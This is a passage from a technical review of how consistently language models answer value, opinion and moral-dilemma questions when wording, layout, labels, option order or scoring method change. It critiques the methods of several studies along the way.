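Kamal and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to remove sampling noise, and applied the same seven kinds of change to questions with and without correct answers. Three of their six datasets have answer keys: MMLU, ARC (school science) and CulturalBench-Easy (knowledge about cultures). The other three are the Political Compass Test, the World Values Survey and ValueBench, a collection of items on value orientations. They tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and instructed them in every prompt to select exactly one labelled option.

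The table gives the average consistency ratios, where 1 means that every variant produced the same answer.

| Kind of change | Value and opinion items | Items with an answer key | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | 0.933 | 0.938 | 0.005 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.928 | 0.943 | 0.015 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.917 | 0.938 | 0.021 |
| Paraphrase | 0.888 | 0.938 | 0.050 |
| New labels | 0.771 | 0.827 | 0.057 |
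| New layout | 0.743 | 0.873 | 0.130 |
| New option order | 0.328 | 0.485 | 0.157 |

Small changes in wording had little effect on the answers. When some words were replaced with near-synonyms, about 7% of the variants of value items got a different answer from the majority one, hardly more than for factual items. Paraphrasing had a somewhat larger effect, but Kamal and colleagues paraphrased the instruction that tells the model how to answer, not the item. The 0.888 figure therefore reflects the effect of rewording the instruction, not of rewording an item such as "all authority should be questioned".

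Layout had a much larger effect, and one more specific to value items. Changing separators, spacing, capital letters and the arrangement of the fields led to a different answer from the majority in about a quarter of variants on value items, twice the share on items with an answer key. Kamal and colleagues suggest that having a correct answer keeps the model's response stable, whereas on a value item it may treat wording, labels or order as evidence of how it should respond. Near-ties could produce the same pattern even if the model doesn't treat these features as evidence, because a small change can flip a choice between two almost equally likely options, whereas a model that knows the answer to a science question is not so evenly split.

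Averaged over all seven kinds of change, consistency was 0.787 on the value items and 0.849 on the others. Excluding changes to option order raises these averages to 0.863 and 0.910 and narrows the gap from 0.062 to 0.047.

Kamal and colleagues tested for significance with a regression that allows for repeated answers to the same item and models whether each variant matched the item's majority answer. They found significant effects of the model, the dataset, the kind of change and their interactions. They also report that the kind of change mattered most on the value datasets, with a chi-squared statistic of 1,147 for the World Values Survey against 97 for MMLU. But the six figures behind this claim are identical to those for Gemma alone in the paper's appendix. Llama and Mistral follow the same pattern, while Qwen's largest statistic is for ARC (1,007) and its smallest is for the Political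 Compass Test (173). These statistics also grow with the number of items, so they don't reliably show the size of an effect. The averages in the table are better evidence that value items are less stable, though they may not hold for every model.

### The option-order figure has two opposite readings

A ratio of 0.328 on four options is well below the 0.53 that four randomly picked answers would average, given that some of them coincide by chance. With only a few variants, the answers have to change systematically as the options move to produce a ratio that low.

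There are two ways for this to happen. Suppose a researcher presents four options in their original order, in reverse, and in the three rotations that move options from the front to the back. One imaginary model always picks the option at the top. Another always picks "strongly agree", wherever it stands. Their consistency ratios depend on whether the researcher compares the text of the chosen option or just its letter:

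| Model | Comparing the text chosen | Comparing the letter chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the top option | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Always picks "strongly agree" | 1.0 | 0.4 |

If Kamal and colleagues compared the text of the answers, 0.328 is close to the score of a model that chooses only by position, and the models' answers barely depended on the content of the value items. If they compared the answer letters, 0.328 is close to the score of a model that follows the content perfectly.

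The paper does not make clear which comparison was made. It states that answers given with substitute labels were converted back to the original letters, so "1" and "A" count as the same answer. For reordered options, it mentions tracking the correct answer "when one exists", but value items have no correct answer.

The factual items help to check whether the researchers compared the text of the answers or only their letters. If they compared text, average consistency cannot be lower than average accuracy, because an item's most common answer is at least as frequent as its correct answer. A consistency of 0.485 would then mean that the models got fewer than half of the reordered factual questions right. This is possible, since the small Gemma model that Hua and colleagues tested did even worse with its worst template, but such accuracy would be low for questions of this sort. This gives some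 reason to suspect that the researchers compared letters in at least part of the data. Until the scoring is clear, 0.328 is not a reliable estimate of the position effect on value items. The figures for wording and layout do not have this problem, because those changes leave each option with its letter.

### Whether the scoring method makes values look unstable

Kamal and colleagues read one answer per prompt, while Shen and colleagues asked whether reading answers another way would make the same models' answers more consistent. They put 206 World Values Survey questions to instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Falcon and Bloomz families, and to the text-completion versions of some of them. Each question came in three templates. One was a plain instruction, one started the model's reply with "Certainly! I would select option", and one first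 showed a solved example about which animal lives in water. In a separate comparison, they reversed the order of the options or replaced the option letters with digits, and averaged the results over the three templates.

None of the three scoring methods produced stable values for every model. Mid-size models changed their top answer on a considerable share of questions under all three, and Shen and colleagues advise caution with such models even when a study uses several prompts. Larger models were steadier under every method. Averaging over the templates did not remove the effects of order and labels.

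Scoring the whole answer string by its perplexity looked best, with the smallest shifts in the answer distribution on every model and fewer changes of the top answer on Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral. The smaller shifts are partly a result of arithmetic, because perplexity averages over tokens, which pulls the options' scores together. Suppose two answers have four tokens each, and the model gives one 16 times the probability of the other. The full probabilities split 94/6. Perplexity uses the fourth root of that ratio, which is 2, so its scores split 67/33. If a new template makes the two answers equally probable, the full probabilities move by 44 percentage points and the perplexity scores by only 17. Fewer changes of the top answer are better evidence for perplexity scoring, because taking a root doesn't change which of two answers with the same number of tokens ranks higher.

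For generated text, Shen and colleagues took the majority of ten sampled replies, without a retest baseline. If a model is split 60/40 between two answers, two batches of ten replies to the same prompt will have different majorities about 39% of the time, with ties broken at random. Some of the instability they measured in generated text is therefore random variation. But answers read from token scores, which involve no sampling, were also unstable, so random variation cannot explain all of it.

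Results from the text-completion models support the idea that a model's top answer changes more easily when options are nearly tied. Most of these models changed their top answer more often than the instruction-tuned versions did, even though their probability distributions moved less. Shen and colleagues infer that the options' probabilities were closer together in the text-completion models, so small shifts were enough to change the top answer.

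Models that changed their answers between templates also tended to change them when the order or labels changed. Across models, the correlation between the two mismatch rates was 0.90 for token scores, 0.65 for perplexity and 0.93 for generated text. This suggests a general weakness that some models have more than others, whereas Kamal and colleagues conclude from their interactions that robustness is not a single property of a model. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because the models that Shen and colleagues tested vary in size by a factor of more than 20. If small models are worse at everything, the correlations will be high even when models of similar size have different weaknesses.

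Shen and colleagues also checked whether the steadier answers still respond to relevant information. They told the models to answer as someone from a particular country, such as Egypt or Mexico, and compared the answers with that country's survey results. In nearly every case the answers moved closer to the survey results. This included answers scored by perplexity, so that method's stability is not merely insensitivity to the prompt. The generated replies of Falcon, Mistral and Llama-3.1-70B moved less. If such a model gives stable replies under a new template, that may be partly because its replies change little in general.

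### Reversed scales and the differences between countries

Readers can't judge from a flip rate whether the changes are large enough to alter a study's conclusion. Many researchers study which country's values a model resembles most, so in *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compared the effect of changing the format with the typical difference between countries in human surveys.

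The study used 180 questions with four-point scales from GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset that combines the World Values Survey with Pew Research Center surveys, along with human answers from 15 countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, about a third of one step on a four-point scale (0.333). GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large answered the same questions three times at temperature 0.

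One comparison reversed the scale. In the ascending version of a question about religion, 1 meant "very important" and 4 meant "not at all important", and the descending version reversed these labels. The other comparison changed only whether the model answered with a number or with the exact text of its chosen option. Both changes significantly altered the answers of all five models, often by more than 0.114.

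This is a serious problem for studies of cultural alignment, because if changing "reply with the number" to "reply with the text" moves a model by more than the typical distance between countries, it can also change which country the model appears to resemble. This does not mean that formatting matters more than human disagreement, since the standard deviation describes differences between national results, and people within one country disagree far more than that. Shifts in opposite directions also cancel out in this measure, so many individual answers can change while the average barely moves.

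Khan and colleagues define their effect size as the difference between two averages, each multiplied by its share of the sample. When the samples are the same size, this formula gives half the plain difference, but they also describe the measure as the plain difference. If they applied the formula literally, the actual shifts were twice as large as reported.

The other detail concerns only the reversed scale, where a model that answers "very important" both times gives a 1 on the ascending scale and a 4 on the descending one. Unless the researchers convert the second answer back, the model appears to have moved from one end of the scale to the other. Khan and colleagues report giving all questions the same direction before the experiment, but they do not say outright that they converted the reversed answers. They probably did, since otherwise every steady answer would count as a change. Even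 so, the answer-type comparison is safer evidence, because the options and their numbers are the same in both versions. Reversing the scale also changes both the position of each option and the number attached to it, so the result cannot separate their effects.

In a further experiment, the same models judged pairs of cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, with 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. Changing the rating scale from four points to five or six had effects between 0.03 and 0.09, depending on the dimension. Changing the role in the prompt between hiring manager, career coach and job applicant had effects of up to 0.37 on the same measure. Khan and colleagues call the variations in role trivial, but the hiring manager's prompt describes an organisation "focused on improvement and progress", while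 the applicant's mentions skills and career aspirations. Role had its largest effect on long-term versus short-term orientation, where a mention of progress could plausibly matter. The smaller effects of scale length are therefore a better estimate of what a pure surface change does.

Asking for two or three sentences of reasoning had effects of up to 0.77, again on long-term orientation, compared with at most 0.17 for rating the letters separately instead of side by side. Unlike a surface change such as a new font or label, a request for reasons gives the model a chance to work out a different answer. Two studies can therefore disagree because one of them asked the model to explain its answer.

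### Medical decisions stay stable under paraphrase

The most stable results come from a different kind of item, the 50 medical dilemmas in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, each of which has two defensible recommendations. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding in the brain, and the parents want all life-sustaining treatment to continue. The model has to recommend either continued ventilation with a new central line or comfort-focused care.

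The paraphrase test used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A language model split each description into neutral background and phrases that carried a value, such as a patient's wishes. The researchers then varied only one value phrase at a time, with ten paraphrases at each of five strengths. They ran each version ten times at temperature 1 and counted a decision as a flip if it differed from the model's majority decision on the unmodified case.

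Reversing the meaning of the value phrases raised the flip rate to 23%, 20 points above the 3% retest baseline. With paraphrasing, the average flip rate stayed below 9% at every strength, less than 6 points above the baseline.

The baseline and the reversal make this result better controlled than those of the questionnaire studies above, but the models still made their usual decision in 77% of trials after the reversal. The medical facts may reasonably have outweighed a single reversed phrase. So part of the stability under paraphrase comes from decisions that the value phrases could not have changed, however they were worded.

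The claim that paraphrasing was statistically indistinguishable from rerunning the case also needs qualifying, because the test behind it compares ranks and can miss an effect confined to a few cases. If three of the 50 dilemmas flipped completely under paraphrase and the other 47 did not react, the average flip rate would rise by 6 points, but most of the ranks would stay the same. An average below 9% is therefore better evidence that answers are stable across the whole set than that they are stable for any particular dilemma.

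When the researchers removed the instruction to recommend one of the two options, ten models still recommended one in about 99% of their replies. Several of the older models that Röttger and colleagues tested gave no valid answers without such an instruction. The median share of cases in which at least 90% of recommendations were identical was 80% with the instruction and 77% without it. These figures measure agreement among replies to the same prompt, so they do not show how often removing the instruction changed the recommendation.

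### Urgent choices can vary without any rewording

Recent models are sometimes less steady on concrete scenarios. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts in which a person or animal faces little risk and a nearby object is about to be damaged. In one, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of clean water when an e-reader falls in. The model can lead the dog out or retrieve the e-reader, and whichever it leaves will stay in the water for another minute. Nine models answered 285 such prompts, four times each.

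With little or no thinking before the reply, GPT-5.6 Sol did not switch between dog and reader, or their equivalents, on 92% of the prompts. The figure was 88% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 25% for MiniMax M3. A model with a 70/30 split on every prompt would also be expected to score 25%, and its retest baseline would be 42%.

More thinking usually made the stated values more stable. Stability rose from 25% to 84% for MiniMax M3 when the amount of thinking was left to the model, and from 31% to 54% for Qwen3.5-27B when thinking was switched on. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed between 87% and 93% at all settings. A stability figure therefore applies to a model at a particular thinking setting, and a researcher who turns thinking off to save money may get noisier values.

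The models' choices did depend on the facts of the scene. When Li and colleagues rewrote ten scenes so that the person or animal was in real danger and the object was not, all nine models put the person or animal first in at least 85% of replies. Two considerations of similar weight explain the instability on the main prompts better than a failure to understand the scene does.

Another of their experiments compared rewording text with changing its content. In each conversation, the model had already stated correctly that the object was at greater risk. Before asking for the final choice, the researchers kept those statements, paraphrased them, or replaced them with text of the same length that left out which side was at greater risk. The percentages show how often the model then put the object first.

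| Model | Original statements | Paraphrased | Risk comparison removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 39.8% | 38.8% | 45.8% |
| dots3-note-prev | 97.1% | 91.4% | 81.5% |

In Qwen3.5-27B, paraphrasing the comparison changed the rate by one point, and removing it changed the rate by six. The confidence interval for the effect of removal ran from −21 to +4, so there was no clear effect to compare with the paraphrase. In dots3-note-prev, removing the comparison lowered the rate by 15.6 points, and paraphrasing it lowered the rate by 5.7. Without the paraphrase control, the researchers would have attributed the whole 15.6-point drop to the loss of information, even though rewording alone produced a drop more than a third as large.

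### Why some studies find stable answers and others do not

Newer models may be steadier, which would be an obvious explanation, and some evidence supports it. Shen and colleagues found that larger models were steadier. GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly unanimous recommendations on 92% of the medical dilemmas, compared with 80% for GPT-5.2. But the five models that Khan and colleagues tested were among the strongest of late 2024 and early 2025, and changing the answer type still changed their answers. MiniMax M3 is newer than all of them and often gives contradictory answers to an identical prompt. None of these studies applied the same surface changes to the same items on old and new models, so they can't isolate the effect of progress.

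Concrete scenarios might help because they give the model reasons to prefer one side. "All authority should be questioned" doesn't specify whose authority or in what circumstances, and a model may fill the gap differently each time. The medical cases were written to close such gaps. They state what the patient wants, rule out an obvious third option and make it hard to postpone the decision. Across 12 models, the median model gave nearly unanimous recommendations on 82% of the cases, including many that divided the 25 physicians who took the same test. However, several models were close to evenly split on the Labrador and its equivalents, which are just as concrete, so detail produces stable answers only when it clearly favours one side.

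Stricter checks on paraphrases could explain part of the difference, since a rewrite that changes the meaning should change some answers. Li and colleagues, for example, had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite all 285 of their prompts, with instructions to preserve every physical fact, the two actions and their order. Two other models then separately judged whether each rewrite kept the meaning, kept the constraints of the task, read as natural English and changed the wording substantially. The researchers excluded any rewrite that either model objected to. The remaining 262 covered all 34 types of scene, and the researchers found no change of meaning in the 50 they read.

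The check excluded 8% of the rewrites, some of them possibly for clumsy English or for changing too little. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* left 18% of its pairs out of its main scoring, while Moore and colleagues removed fewer than 1% of their paraphrases. If 8% of the rewrites in an unscreened set changed the meaning, and all of those changed the answer, they would add about 8 percentage points to the flip rate, as much as the entire effect in some paraphrase studies. A small paraphrase effect from an unscreened set is therefore hard to interpret. But screening cannot explain why the medical decisions were so stable, because that study describes no separate check of its paraphrases, and any changes in meaning would have raised its flip rate. Screening also cannot explain the effects of layout, labels and answer type, because the wording of the item stays the same in those tests.

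The kind of change explains more than any of these factors. In the experiments of Kamal and colleagues, 11% of the variants departed from the majority answer when the instruction was paraphrased, and 7% when near-synonyms replaced some of the words. In the medical study, the rate under paraphrase was below 9%. The measures differ, since only one study sampled its answers at temperature 1, but the results are close, even though one study used abstract survey items and open model families and the other used detailed cases and frontier models. The large effects come from changes to how a prompt presents the answers or asks for them, such as a new layout, other labels, a reversed scale, or a number in place of text.

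The medical study did not test the effect of swapping or relabelling the choices. Its researchers randomised the order of the two recommendations when they constructed each case and then kept that order. In the paraphrase test, every reply also had to name "Choice 1" or "Choice 2" in a fixed format. The same three models might be just as stable under those changes, but the paraphrase results give no evidence either way.

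## Experiments that rename or reorder the answer options

In most multiple-choice prompts, "A" is the first option, so a model that keeps answering "A" may favour either the letter (a label effect) or the top of the list (a position effect). Kamal and colleagues changed labels and order separately. On value items, changing the labels alone lowered the consistency ratio to 0.771. A researcher has to combine both changes to find out which effect is at work.

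### Separating a label effect from a position effect

Suppose a model must choose whom a self-driving car should spare. The table shows the four possible versions of the prompt and how three imaginary models would respond. One always spares the passengers, one always answers "Case 1", and one always takes the first option.

| Version | What the model reads | Spares the passengers | Answers "Case 1" | Takes the first option |
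|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original | Case 1. Passengers / Case 2. Pedestrians | Passengers | Passengers | Passengers |
| 2. Text moved, labels stay | Case 1. Pedestrians / Case 2. Passengers | Passengers | Pedestrians | Pedestrians |
| 3. Labels swapped, text stays | Case 2. Passengers / Case 1. Pedestrians | Passengers | Pedestrians | Passengers |
| 4. Both | Case 2. Pedestrians / Case 1. Passengers | Passengers | Passengers | Pedestrians |

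Moving the text shows which two models ignore the content, but doesn't distinguish between them. Swapping the labels does, because only the model that follows the label changes its choice.

Real models usually respond to content, label and position at once. Their separate contributions are easiest to write in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an answer divided by the probability of the other answer. Let $d$ be the model's preference for the passengers, $\lambda$ its pull towards "Case 1" and $\pi$ its pull towards the first option. If the three simply add up, the log-odds of sparing the passengers in the four versions are

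$$o_1 = d+\lambda+\pi,\quad o_2 = d-\lambda-\pi,\quad o_3 = d-\lambda+\pi,\quad o_4 = d+\lambda-\pi$$

and the two effects follow from the answers:

$$\lambda = \frac{(o_1+o_4)-(o_2+o_3)}{4}, \qquad \pi = \frac{(o_1+o_3)-(o_2+o_4)}{4}$$

A study that moves only the text compares $o_1$ with $o_2$, which measures the sum $\lambda+\pi$. If a model favours both the label "Case 1" and the last option, the sum can be close to zero even when both effects are large.

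### The Moral Machine study under other labels

In the Moral Machine experiment, people chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Takemoto later gave similar scenarios to language models and concluded that most of them, like people, favour humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated his experiment to test whether these preferences hold when the prompt changes slightly.

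The scenarios vary nine attributes: the potential victims' number, species, age, social status, fitness and gender; whether they obey the law; whether they are passengers or pedestrians; and whether the car stays on course or swerves.

Oh and Demberg first tested Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, on 50,000 scenarios. With the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2", the model chose Case 1 in 53% of its valid replies. When the researchers changed only the labels, to "(A)" and "(B)", almost every valid reply was "(B)", and the model's apparent preferences on the nine attributes almost entirely reversed.

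The new labels did not necessarily change the model's attitude to age or gender. Oh and Demberg suspected a flaw in the scenarios, since a model that always answers "(B)" should show no preferences, and they found one in Takemoto's code. In scenarios that set humans against pets, for example, Case 1 spared the pets 6,278 times and the humans 2,039 times. A model that always chose the same case would therefore appear to have a preference, for pets if it chose the first case and for humans if it chose the second.

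They then generated new scenarios in which each attribute was equally likely to appear in either case. Two versions of OLMo, another small open model, chose Case 2 in 99% and 96% of these scenarios. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less one-sided and showed preferences on several attributes, though often not the ones that Takemoto had reported. Oh and Demberg also tested four of the open models with altered prompts. The table gives the share of valid answers that switched from the scenario chosen under the original prompt to the other one.

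| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(A)" and "(B)" as labels | 53.2% | 38.3% | 36.4% | 19.8% |
| Labels swapped, text stays | 65.0% | 10.0% | 38.8% | 36.7% |
| Text moved, labels stay | 51.7% | 78.2% | 43.1% | 19.3% |
| Double bars between sections | 25.4% | 11.5% | 28.2% | 10.9% |

The new labels reversed between a fifth and a half of the decisions. Some of these reversals are random variation, because Oh and Demberg sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.6. They report no retest baseline, but the last row of the table gives a rough upper limit on the random variation. On average, the flip rate between two prompts can't be lower than the average of their retest baselines, so random variation should account for at most about 11 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B. If the prompt with "(A)" and "(B)" is no noisier than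 the others, at least 9 of its 19.8 points come from the labels.

Mistral's figures suggest that it favours one place in the list, although Oh and Demberg conclude from them that it prefers a specific label whatever the content. Mistral changed its choice in 78% of cases when the text moved, as a model that favours one place would. It changed its choice in only 10% of cases when the labels were swapped, which a model that followed the label would have done much more often.

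Llama 3.1 70B shows the opposite pattern, with more reversals when only the labels were swapped than when the text moved. This would happen if its label and position effects ran in opposite directions, since moving the text measures only their sum. The model's nearly even split between the two cases on the original prompt (46% to 53%) fits that explanation. Alternatively, the model may have matched the labels to the wrong scenarios, because a list that begins with "Case 2" is unusual.

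Only 12.6% of Llama 3.1 70B's decisions were the same under all 16 prompt versions, and the smaller models were far less consistent. Oh and Demberg take this as a sign that the models cannot reason morally about dilemmas. That conclusion goes beyond the data, partly because such a strict measure falls as more versions are added. Llama 3.1 70B was most consistent in sparing more lives and in sparing humans over pets, where its preferences may have been stronger. When one option killed people and the other spared them, the models were highly accurate across the prompt versions, so they could at least follow the format.

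### Earlier evidence from surveys and exams

Two papers from 2023 had already found that models' multiple-choice answers depend heavily on the letters and order of the options. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a demographic survey by the US Census Bureau. The questions cover topics such as sex, health insurance and income, not values, but the researchers read the answers from the probabilities the models gave each option letter, which was then the standard method for opinion surveys of models.

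Researchers asked each question with its answers in many different orders while the letters stayed in alphabetical order. A model that responded only to the content would choose each letter equally often. Every model instead chose "A" substantially more or less often than that, and models with a few billion parameters or fewer chose it especially often. Models still favoured "A" when the researchers randomised its position in the list, which suggests that the letter itself makes them more likely to choose an answer.

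Averaging over the orders removed the models' letter preference, but very little of their apparent opinions remained. The text-completion models gave almost the same probability to every answer, whatever the question. Instruction-tuned models varied more between questions, but their answers were still more evenly spread than those of any human population in the comparison. This undermines the common claim in opinion studies that a model represents one group better than another, because a model whose averaged answers are nearly uniform will appear closest to whichever group is most evenly divided.

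In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to find out whether models favour certain options because of their letter or their position. They gave 20 models exam questions with known answers. When they always placed the correct answer at A, Llama 30B's accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, rose from 53% to 68%. When they always placed it at D, accuracy fell to 41%. GPT-3.5 did best when the correct answer was at C.

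Zheng and colleagues measured the imbalance by calculating how often each model was right when the correct answer was A, B, C or D, then taking the standard deviation of the four percentages. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters, so that an option labelled "B" could appear anywhere in the list, hardly changed it (5.1 points). Removing the letters and having the model write out its chosen option reduced it to 1.0 point. They concluded that the main cause was "token bias", a prior preference for certain letters, and that position effects existed but were irregular.

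The shuffling result is the cleaner evidence because the model answered with a letter in both conditions. When the researchers removed the letters, they also changed how they scored the open models, from comparing letter probabilities to comparing the likelihood of each option's full text. Hua and colleagues have since found that changing the scoring method can by itself remove much of the apparent instability. *Look at the Text* (2024) raises a related objection, that work on this bias had looked only at first-token probabilities and had not established whether a model's written answers share it.

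Later work has not settled on a single cause. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models lists of up to 160 options and found that their choices clustered near the front. Reversing the numbering did not remove this clustering, so an option's position mattered more than its number. This preference for the start of a very long list may have little to do with a preference for the letter "A" on a four-option exam. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values, treats the size of the bias as well established but its direction as disputed and specific to each model.

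### Order and label effects in newer models

On exam questions, newer and larger models are generally much steadier, although the effect does not shrink consistently with size. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the correct answers to MMLU questions at each of the four letters in turn and measured the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy. When the models answered directly, the gap was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, had a gap of 8.1 points, compared with 6.6 for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Asking the models to think step by step reduced DeepSeek-V4's gap to 1.5 points, but GPT-5.2 still had a gap of 20.8 points on Chinese questions with the same instruction. Because the letters always stayed in alphabetical order, these gaps combine label and position effects.

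Reordering the options can have a small effect on exam answers but a large one on stated values, because the same pull towards the first option changes the probabilities less when the model is nearly certain. Suppose this pull adds 1 to the first option's log-odds. If the model is otherwise 99% sure of an exam answer, moving that answer from first to last place lowers its probability by only about 2 points, from 99.6% to 97.3%. If the model is otherwise evenly split between two options on a values question, the same move lowers the option's probability from 73% to 27%.

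Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested this on moral dilemmas about subjects such as assisted dying and sacrificing one person for others. The experiment ran 1.35 million trials on ten frontier models, which made 23 configurations across various reasoning settings. Huang asked both whether the model approved of an action and whether it opposed it, varied whether "yes" or "no" came first, and in other versions used neutral labels such as A and B or 1 and 2. Combining these changes let Huang separate the effects of the word, the label and the position. Each effect is scored from -1 to 1, where 1 is the largest possible pull.

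Each of the 23 configurations had at least one effect whose confidence interval excluded zero, and 20 still did after a correction for multiple comparisons that also ignored very small effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking had a pull of 0.70 towards the word "no" and one of 0.21 towards the option printed last, although Huang could use only 43% of the planned comparisons for these figures. Claude Haiku 4.5 had pulls of 0.40 and 0.33 in the same directions. Both Gemini models leaned towards the first option instead, but the same model could lean the other way with other labels. It is therefore risky to describe a model as favouring the first or last option without saying which labels the prompt used.

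Labels that are ordinary words can bias answers more than letters do. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) replaced A and B with "yes" and "no" in English questions. The number of answers equivalent to B, now labelled "no", rose by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. The models leaned towards "no" whether it meant disagreement or agreement.

Huang also found a bias that relabelling and reordering the options do not remove. GPT-5.6-Luna, at its lowest reasoning setting, had almost no preference for the word "yes" or "no". But it tended to say it approved of an action when asked whether it approved, and that it opposed the same action when asked whether it opposed it, with a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. The pull persisted with other labels, including digits and symbols. A study that only swapped labels and positions would have rated this model among the most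 reliable.

More reasoning weakened the large effects of words and positions, but not uniformly. Sonnet 4.6's position effect fell from 0.13 to 0.02 at maximum reasoning, while its preference for a particular word showed no clear change. GPT-5.6-Luna's bias towards the affirmative verdict fell to 0.22 at high effort. Claude Opus 5 showed only small effects of any kind at maximum reasoning, but its answers to these dilemmas were so decisive that a bias would have been hard to detect. Li and colleagues report that thinking models are nearly immune to such effects on exam questions, but these results show that the finding does not automatically extend to moral questions.

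### Why a letter or a position might attract answers

The simplest explanation is that a model starts with different probabilities for different tokens. "A" is also an English word, and *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that such tokens may have an advantage because they are more common in text. Zheng and colleagues describe the process with a product:

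$$P(\text{label}) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(\text{label}) \times P_{\text{content}}(\text{text behind the label})$$

If the model gives "A" twice the prior probability of "B" and scores both texts equally, it chooses "A" two-thirds of the time. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the prior becomes a fixed amount added to the log-odds, like $\lambda$ in the earlier formula.

Models favour different letters, so frequency alone does not explain their preferences. Llama 30B favoured A and B, GPT-3.5 favoured C and B, and an instruction-tuned Falcon model did best when the correct answer was D. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* found that some models avoided D rather than preferring A, though its design could not separate the effect of the letter from that of its position.

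The training data might contain more specific patterns, such as exams whose correct answer is often C. Zheng and colleagues considered this and found no consistent pattern among Llama models of different sizes, despite their having the same training data. The models are therefore not simply copying the data's letter frequencies, but models of different sizes may still learn different things from the same examples. Patterns in the prompt can also matter. In tests by Li and colleagues, adding five solved examples before each question increased Qwen3-1.7B's gap from 15.3 to 56.9 points.

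A third possibility is that some models link a label only weakly to its text. To answer with a letter, a model must choose one of the texts and then produce its letter. If the second step fails, the model's prior preference for a letter determines the answer, even when it clearly prefers one of the texts. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest something similar for small models, because the ability to answer lettered exam questions appears only above a certain size. Weak links between labels and texts would also explain why the imbalance fell when Zheng and colleagues removed the letters, and why the answers of much larger models changed when Khan and colleagues asked for an option's text instead of its number.

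The three explanations are compatible, and weak binding makes any prior preference more visible. None of them requires the model to be undecided between the options, but Mazeika and colleagues propose a fourth explanation that does require this.

### Whether always answering "A" expresses indifference

When Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to forced choices, they noticed that models sometimes gave the same letter after the two options were swapped. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever of the two was Option A. With $10,000 on offer it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car in both. They conclude that GPT-4o has meaningful preferences, but has learned to answer "A" when it doesn't prefer either option. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B" in such cases.

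For their main evidence, Mazeika and colleagues fitted utility models to the choices of a wide range of language models, with and without averaging each pair over both orders. If a language model picks whichever option is labelled A in both orders, averaging produces a 50–50 split, which is how a utility model represents indifference. The averaged version predicted held-out choices markedly better, and they call this strong evidence that order effects are a learned way of indicating neutrality.

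But a model with a fixed bias towards "A" would produce the same results without being indifferent. Suppose it prefers $3,000 to the car by 0.5 points, and being Option A adds 1 point to an outcome's score. The model picks the outcome with the higher score, so it picks Option A whether that is the money or the car.

| Sum offered | Preference for the money over the car | Total with the money as A | Total with the car as A | Choices |
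|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | -2 | -1 | -3 | Car both times |
| $3,000 | +0.5 | +1.5 | -0.5 | "A" both times |
| $10,000 | +3 | +4 | +2 | Money both times |

The imaginary model behaves exactly as GPT-4o does, yet it prefers the money at $3,000. Averaging its answers over both orders would give a 50–50 split and make it look indifferent.

Averaging over the two orders should also improve the utility model's predictions under either explanation, because the utility model has no term for the letter. A fixed lean towards "A" raises an outcome's probability in one order and lowers it equally in the other, so averaging cancels the lean whether or not the language model has a preference. The cancellation is less complete when a probability is already near 0% or 100% and can't move much further. Huang and Zhang (2026) note this limit for yes/no answers in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. The better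 fit is a good reason to ask in both orders, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

The experiment also leaves open whether GPT-4o follows the letter or the position, because Option A always came first. Listing Option B first would answer this. If GPT-4o then switched to "B" on the close pairs, it would not be using the letter "A" to express indifference, but it could still be expressing it by choosing the first option.

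A useful test of indifference is whether the bias appears only on close pairs. A strong bias on pairs where the model clearly prefers one outcome would count against indifference. But a bias found only on close pairs would not confirm it, since a fixed lean also decides only close pairs, as in the table. The researcher needs a separate measure of closeness, such as ratings of each outcome, because the bias itself can make a pair look close in the forced choices.

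Huang made this kind of comparison for yes/no answers, using ratings to estimate how strongly each model favoured one course of action on a scale from -1 to 1. The bias towards one answer word was largest near zero and disappeared where the model clearly favoured one action. For some configurations, though, the bias was equivalent to a shift of about 0.4, so it could reverse the decision on dilemmas where the model's own ratings favoured one side by up to 0.4, which is hard to call indifference. Letters may have different effects from "yes" and "no", and nobody has yet repeated the analysis on the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used.

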